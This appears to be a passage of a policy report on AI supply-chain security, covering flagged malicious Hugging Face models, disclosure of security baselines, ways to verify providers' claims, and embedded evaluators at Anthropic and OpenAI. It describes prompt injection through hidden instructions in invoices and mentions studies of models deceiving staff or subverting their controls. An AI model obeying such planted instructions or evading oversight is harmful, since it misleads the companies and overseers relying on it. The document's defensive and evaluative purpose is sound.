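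Discussion also tends to take place on the original model's page. On Hugging Face, Google's Gemma 2B had 80 discussions, while one version fine-tuned from it, with far fewer users, had three. A developer who read only the fine-tuned version's page would miss most of what other people had found.

### Tracing models that carry a warning

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) also studied models that already had a public security warning. For *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, they started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. Some had backdoors built into their architecture, and others contained operations that could do harm while the model ran. A third threat came from files in formats such as pickle, which can hold program code as well as weights. Loading such a file can run an attacker's code on the developer's computer.

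The researchers then looked for the flagged models in four places:

| Where they looked | How they traced the models | Flagged models found | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Searched GitHub for each model's exact name | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 projects |
| Packages | Checked which of those projects also publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 projects |
| Derived models | Followed the tags on Hugging Face that name a model's base model | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models, 43 of them also flagged |
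| Applications | Searched the code of Spaces, the web applications that Hugging Face hosts | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

One small model, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, appeared in all four places. People had downloaded it more than 655,000 times. Its name appeared in 449 projects on GitHub and 82 applications on Hugging Face, and developers had fine-tuned 24 other models from it. Activepieces, an office automation tool, used it in a plugin and published the resulting code in container images, which bundle an application with everything it needs to run. Only four of the 24 fine-tuned models had switched to SafeTensors, and the scanner hadn't checked most of the 24.

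Downstream developers can therefore easily miss a warning on the original model's page. The base-model tag connects a derived model to its parent, but nothing connects either model to every project, package and application that uses it. Nguyen and colleagues had to combine several sources to trace the whole path, and they conclude that existing metadata and tools link these layers only partially. An SBOM for AI could record some of the missing links if each company in the chain kept one.

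To learn how the code loads the models, which a model's name alone doesn't show, the researchers examined 1,156 Python files from 817 projects, leaving out test files. They turned each file into a graph of how data and control move through the program, replaced the flagged model's name with a standard label, and had software search for structures that recurred around that label.

They found four patterns in how programs used a model's name. Some programs passed the name directly to a function that loads or downloads the model, some stored it in a variable first, some passed it through a helper function, and some used it only under certain conditions. None of the four patterns included a check of the model's hash or origin before loading. The conditions had other purposes, such as choosing between models or checking whether a copy was already on the machine.

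For the most relevant frameworks, the researchers also compared each flagged flaw with the way the code loaded the model. They identified 554 loading paths where the flaw could matter, and in 553 of them the code met the conditions for it:

- 272 used functions that offered no safeguard against unsafe files.
- 261 used functions with a safeguard that the developer had switched off or not requested.
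- 20 loaded models with flaws that take effect while the model runs, again without protection.

In 48 cases, the developer had explicitly allowed the model's page to supply code for the program to run.

These figures measure exposure, not successful attacks. The researchers didn't run the programs, and some of the code may never load the model. The most frequently mentioned model was one that Hugging Face made for testing, and most of its 976 mentions were in automated software tests. Leaving out a safeguard isn't always dangerous, because a newer version of a framework may apply it by default. But the search missed private code and any program that assembles a model's name while it runs, so actual use could be higher.

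The finding that nobody checks the models also needs qualifying. A search for recurring patterns will miss a precaution that only a few developers take, and a company might verify its models outside the code, for example in an internal store from which all its programs download them. The results do show that checks in the code itself are rare, which is still a problem.

It is also unclear whether the developers failed to read the warnings or read them and did nothing. Nguyen and colleagues didn't ask them or separate mentions added before a model was flagged from those added afterwards. A developer who chose a model in 2023 may have done so before any warning existed and had no reason to check again.

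Even so, the study suggests that publishing a baseline may not be enough. A warning about a dangerous file is among the easiest security information to act on, because it identifies one model and the remedy is often simple, such as using a safer format. A statement that hidden instructions succeed in 1.2% of attempts requires much more thought. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the insurer, because many GitHub projects are experiments or coursework, and a regulated company with a security team should do better.

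The researchers would move the warnings to where developers load models. Many frameworks rely on the same few functions to download models from Hugging Face, so a warning or an approval step in those functions would reach even developers who never open a model's page. Developers of ordinary software already have tools that alert them when a project depends on a package with a known flaw. In the meantime, the insurer could make all its programs download models from an internal store, and add a model only after someone has checked its signature, format and warnings.

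This works well for facts that software can check. If a provider expects a person to read each invoice before approving a payment, that would be harder to check automatically.

### Whether better information prevents breaches

None of these four studies measured whether companies that receive a security baseline suffer fewer breaches than those that don't. On this evidence, the case for communicating baselines rests on plausible but untested reasoning about what recipients need to know.

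Companies that ask for a security baseline probably have more security staff and would have fewer breaches anyway, so comparing them with companies that don't ask wouldn't show whether the baseline helps. A provider could test this better by sending a detailed baseline to a random half of its customers and its usual documentation to the rest. But breaches may be too rare for this to work. If 2% of customers had a breach each year and the baseline cut that to 1%, the provider would need thousands of customers to detect the difference, and it would have to learn of every breach.

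A smaller experiment could measure what customers do with the baseline. With their permission, the provider could record who opens it and who changes a setting because of it, then send every customer's application the same harmless prompt injection, such as an invoice containing an instruction for the assistant to draft a one-penny payment. If few customers opened the baseline, the provider would have to deliver it differently. If most opened it but changed nothing, the provider should probably rewrite it or make the safer setting the default.

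## How much to disclose and how recipients can check it

If few developers read the security information they already get, publishing more of it may seem pointless. The case for doing so anyway goes like this:

1. A company that builds on a model can't see how secure the model is.
2. It therefore can't pay extra for a more secure model, or add protection where a model is weak.
3. Fuller disclosure lets it do both.
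4. Therefore, fuller disclosure makes models and the applications built on them more secure.

### Hidden quality

George Akerlof described the basic problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using second-hand cars. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that suits an average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, and as they leave the market, the average quality of the cars for sale falls.

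Here is the same problem with models and invented prices. A secure model costs its provider £12 per thousand claims and is worth £14 to the insurer. A weak one costs £6 and is worth £8. If the insurer could tell them apart, it would pay for the secure one. If it can't, and half of all models are secure, it will pay about £11 for either, which doesn't cover the cost of the secure model. Providers then stop making secure models, and when the insurer realises this, the price falls to £8.

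Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, applied Akerlof's idea to computer security in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He also argued that security often fails because the company able to prevent an attack isn't the one that suffers from it. Disclosure helps less with that problem, since an insurer could know exactly how weak its model is and still have nothing better to switch to.

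Only three of the 13 companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index had published tests of how well their protections work. In theory, providers should disclose such results without pressure, through a process that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately described in 1981. The provider with the best results publishes them, customers assume that the silent ones are worse, the next best publishes to escape that suspicion, and so on until only the worst stays silent. This requires customers who notice when a provider hasn't published, and figures that they can compare and trust. The market for models is short of both, which is a reason to require disclosure by law or contract instead of waiting for it.

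Disclosure can lead customers to pay more for secure models, but prices will reflect security only if many customers compare models. Disclosure can also help a single customer compensate for missing security, whatever other customers do. For example, an insurer that reads "not tested on scanned images" can keep scans away from its assistant. This second benefit is therefore more believable for now.

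### Objections to fuller disclosure

In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured everything except the key. Security engineers have extended this principle to other systems. They assume that attackers know the design, and they keep secret only something small that is easy to change. Despite the usual worry that details help attackers, on this view a provider loses little by publishing how it protects its model, because a protection that fails once attackers know how it works was already weak.

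The principle is harder to apply to language models because they have no key. A cipher's owner can replace a leaked key in minutes. But once attackers learn a wording that makes a model obey instructions in an invoice, they can use it until the provider trains the weakness away, which may take weeks or prove impossible. People who downloaded the weights may run the vulnerable version for years. A filter that is a trained model has a similar problem, since an attacker with a copy could try millions of wordings against it in private and send only the ones that pass.

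However, a provider can leave out the wording and the filter, as it would in an early warning, and publish only that instructions in scanned documents work in, say, 8% of attempts. An attacker would learn from this to target scanned documents, which would help a fraudster who can send only three invoices before somebody gets suspicious. It would be much less useful to an attacker with an automated tool and an account with the provider, who would probably find the weakness anyway. Secrecy protects open-weight models least, because attackers can run the same tests on their own machines.

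Another objection to disclosure is that it could reveal trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern that findings could reveal such secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites details about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information.

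That is fair, but the insurer hardly needs any of it. A rival can't build a better model from knowing that attacks worked in 31 of 1,000 attempts, or that a filter doesn't run on a certain platform. Anthropic and OpenAI both published prompt injection results in September, so they evidently considered the risk acceptable. A provider may lose sales over a bad figure, which is how disclosure is supposed to reward security.

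More documents could also leave readers worse informed. If the insurer has six AI suppliers and each sends 200 pages, it needs 40 hours to read them at two minutes a page, and it has to start again with the next release. Providers can reduce the burden by putting the recipient's duties, the untested attacks and the main results on the first page. A platform provider's security team could also read all 200 pages on behalf of thousands of customers and warn them about a weak version, but it couldn't tell them whether an exclusion matters for their own invoices.

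I find the last objection the hardest to answer.

A published baseline could make recipients less secure if they treat it as a guarantee and drop their own protections. Website privacy seals created a similar problem. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe checked little, so its seal appealed most to sites that needed to look respectable. Seals from a somewhat stricter issuer had modest positive value.

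Half of the developers whom Gao, Zahedi and colleagues interviewed already relied on their suppliers to have dealt with failures, so a provider that says nothing doesn't prevent false assurance. Stating prominently what the baseline excludes would also help to prevent it. But Edelman's result suggests that a baseline nobody checks may attract less trustworthy providers.

### Graded disclosure

A provider can meet some of these objections by releasing different details to different people:

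- **A public summary** gives the model version, the filters and who gets them, attack success rates with their test conditions, untested attacks and the recipient's duties.
- **A fuller report under confidentiality** adds results for each scenario, the kinds of attack that worked and the findings of audits.
- **An urgent notice** tells affected companies which versions and uses are unsafe, and what to do until a fix arrives.

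Confidentiality agreements limit what recipients can do with the fuller report. Two insurers that have signed them may be unable to compare what they read, and no journalist or researcher can rank the providers. The fuller report therefore helps a customer protect itself but puts little pressure on the provider. An agreement may also stop an insurer from showing the report to an outside tester, as the EU's confidentiality rules can.

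A public summary can be accurate and still leave out the uncertainty in the private report. In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. A provider could just as easily leave out the uncertainty in an attack success rate, so the public summary should give the same range as the private report.

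Small developers are the most likely to miss out on the fuller report. A two-person company that pays by credit card has no account manager to ask and no lawyer to negotiate an agreement. Providers could offer the report to any customer that accepts standard confidentiality terms online, as many cloud companies do with their audit reports.

Providers of open-weight models often don't know who their users are, which makes it harder to send them urgent notices. People who use a fine-tuned copy may not even know which model it came from. The public summary for these models therefore has to contain nearly everything a recipient needs. Secrecy also protects these models least, so their providers have the least justification for keeping the summary short.

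### Four ways to check a claim

The cheapest evidence is the provider's own statement. It is worth more in a contract, where a false one could cost the provider money, but the recipient still has to find out that it was false. A certificate, an outside audit and the recipient's own tests can each support some claims and not others:

| Claim | Certificate | Outside audit | Recipient's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
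| Only approved staff can change the training data | Good evidence, if the training systems are in scope | Good evidence | None |
| The host deletes prompts after 30 days | Some evidence | Good evidence, if the auditor also inspects logs and backups | None |
| An injection filter runs on this platform | Little evidence | Good evidence for the date of the audit | Some evidence, though the model itself may have resisted the attack |
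| Hidden instructions work in 1% of attempts | None | Good evidence, if the auditor reruns the tests | Good evidence about the recipient's own application only |

An ISO 27001 certificate, for example, shows that an outside body examined how a company manages information security within a stated scope. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to confirm that this scope includes the systems for training models, handling data and running the service. The insurer should also read the scope, because a genuine certificate could cover only a provider's offices and customer records.

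It also matters who pays for a security evaluation, because vendors who pay for their own can shop around for the most lenient evaluator, as Anderson observed in 2001.

The recipient's own tests avoid that problem. Suppose the provider reports a 1% success rate for hidden instructions, and the insurer tries 300 of them on its assistant. It should expect about three successes. If it gets nine, its rate is almost certainly higher than 1%, because a true rate of 1% would produce nine or more successes in fewer than one in 200 sets of 300 attempts, assuming the attempts are independent. The provider may still have been honest, since invoices could be harder for the model than the documents the provider used in its tests.

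A test in which no attacks succeed would be less informative than it looks. The insurer's staff are probably worse at writing attacks than a specialist firm, so a low success rate may only reflect their lack of skill. The insurer's own tests are therefore better at showing that a good figure doesn't apply than at confirming it. The insurer should also get permission before testing, because the provider's terms may restrict attacks on its service.

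### What an auditor examines under AIS-02

Auditors of model providers confirm that a formal baseline covers every stage from collecting data to retiring the model, that deployed systems follow it and that the provider reviews it. The Cloud Security Alliance also has them check three other things:

- The provider classifies models by risk, purpose, data sensitivity and regulatory exposure, and applies controls to match.
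- The baseline addresses the main AI risks, such as adversarial inputs and data poisoning, and fits the relevant laws and standards.
- The provider has a way to detect departures from the baseline, such as unauthorised configuration changes or unexpected model behaviour.

An auditor could complete all six checks by reading documents and inspecting systems, without attacking the model. Other controls do cover attack tests. For AIS-04, auditors take a sample of models and confirm that each went through adversarial testing before release. For AIS-05, they check that the provider deals with the findings. These checks would show the insurer that testing happened, but not that the published success rate is correct.

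For platform providers, the AIS-02 checks include reading a sample of security alerts and incident reports to see how well monitoring works. Under a separate control on independent assessments, the Cloud Security Alliance has auditors check whether those assessments covered the third-party models connected to the platform, and look for declarations that the assessors are independent of the component suppliers. An auditor who does this carefully might well notice that the platform provider relies on a filter the model provider doesn't supply.

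### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let outside researchers work inside their companies. Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so evaluators should examine the confidential material and publish evidence and conclusions. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

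The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms of Anthropic's arrangement with METR. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified.

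METR's publications so far have had different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut any part of it, but made no redactions.

The evaluators saw far more for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. Wider access may therefore make a verdict better informed but harder for readers to check.

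An evaluator can also disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the pilot's publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.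 Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can request redactions of other non-public information. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. Transluce will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

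In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, which Anthropic had also acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

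Funding differs too. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture for its evaluations but considers pooled or government funding better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

### What an application provider could learn from them

These assessments mostly concern the behaviour of models inside the companies that train them, so they overlap only partly with the insurer's questions:

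| What the insurer wants to know | Closest outside assessment | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| How often do instructions hidden in invoices work? | Accenture's attack tests on Anthropic's models and safeguards | Published success rates, and tests on scanned documents |
| Might the model deceive staff about a payment? | Transluce's review of OpenAI's tests for deception | Results with the insurer's tools and instructions |
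| Would the model's written reasoning reveal misbehaviour? | Apollo Research's work on whether such reasoning is detectable | Access to the raw reasoning that the assessors can read |
| Which filters run on the insurer's platform? | None | The whole answer |
| How long does the host keep medical reports? | None | The whole answer |

The evaluators aren't to blame for this gap, because they set out to study loss of control and other large-scale dangers. Even for those dangers, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature, since companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. A security baseline could contain such claims, for example "This filter ran on this service throughout October", which an evaluator with access to the provider's systems could check.

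An evaluator could confirm a few statements of that kind without publishing trade secrets. It could check that the published success rates came from the named version, that the provider reported every test it ran on that version, and that the listed filters were running on the services customers use. The insurer can't check from outside whether the provider reported every test, because a provider that ran ten tests and published the best three would look the same as one that ran only three.

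EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. For the insurer, a repeatable test might be a set of invoices containing harmless hidden instructions, with the evaluator's results for each one. The insurer could run the test on its own assistant, then repeat it whenever the platform provider changed something.
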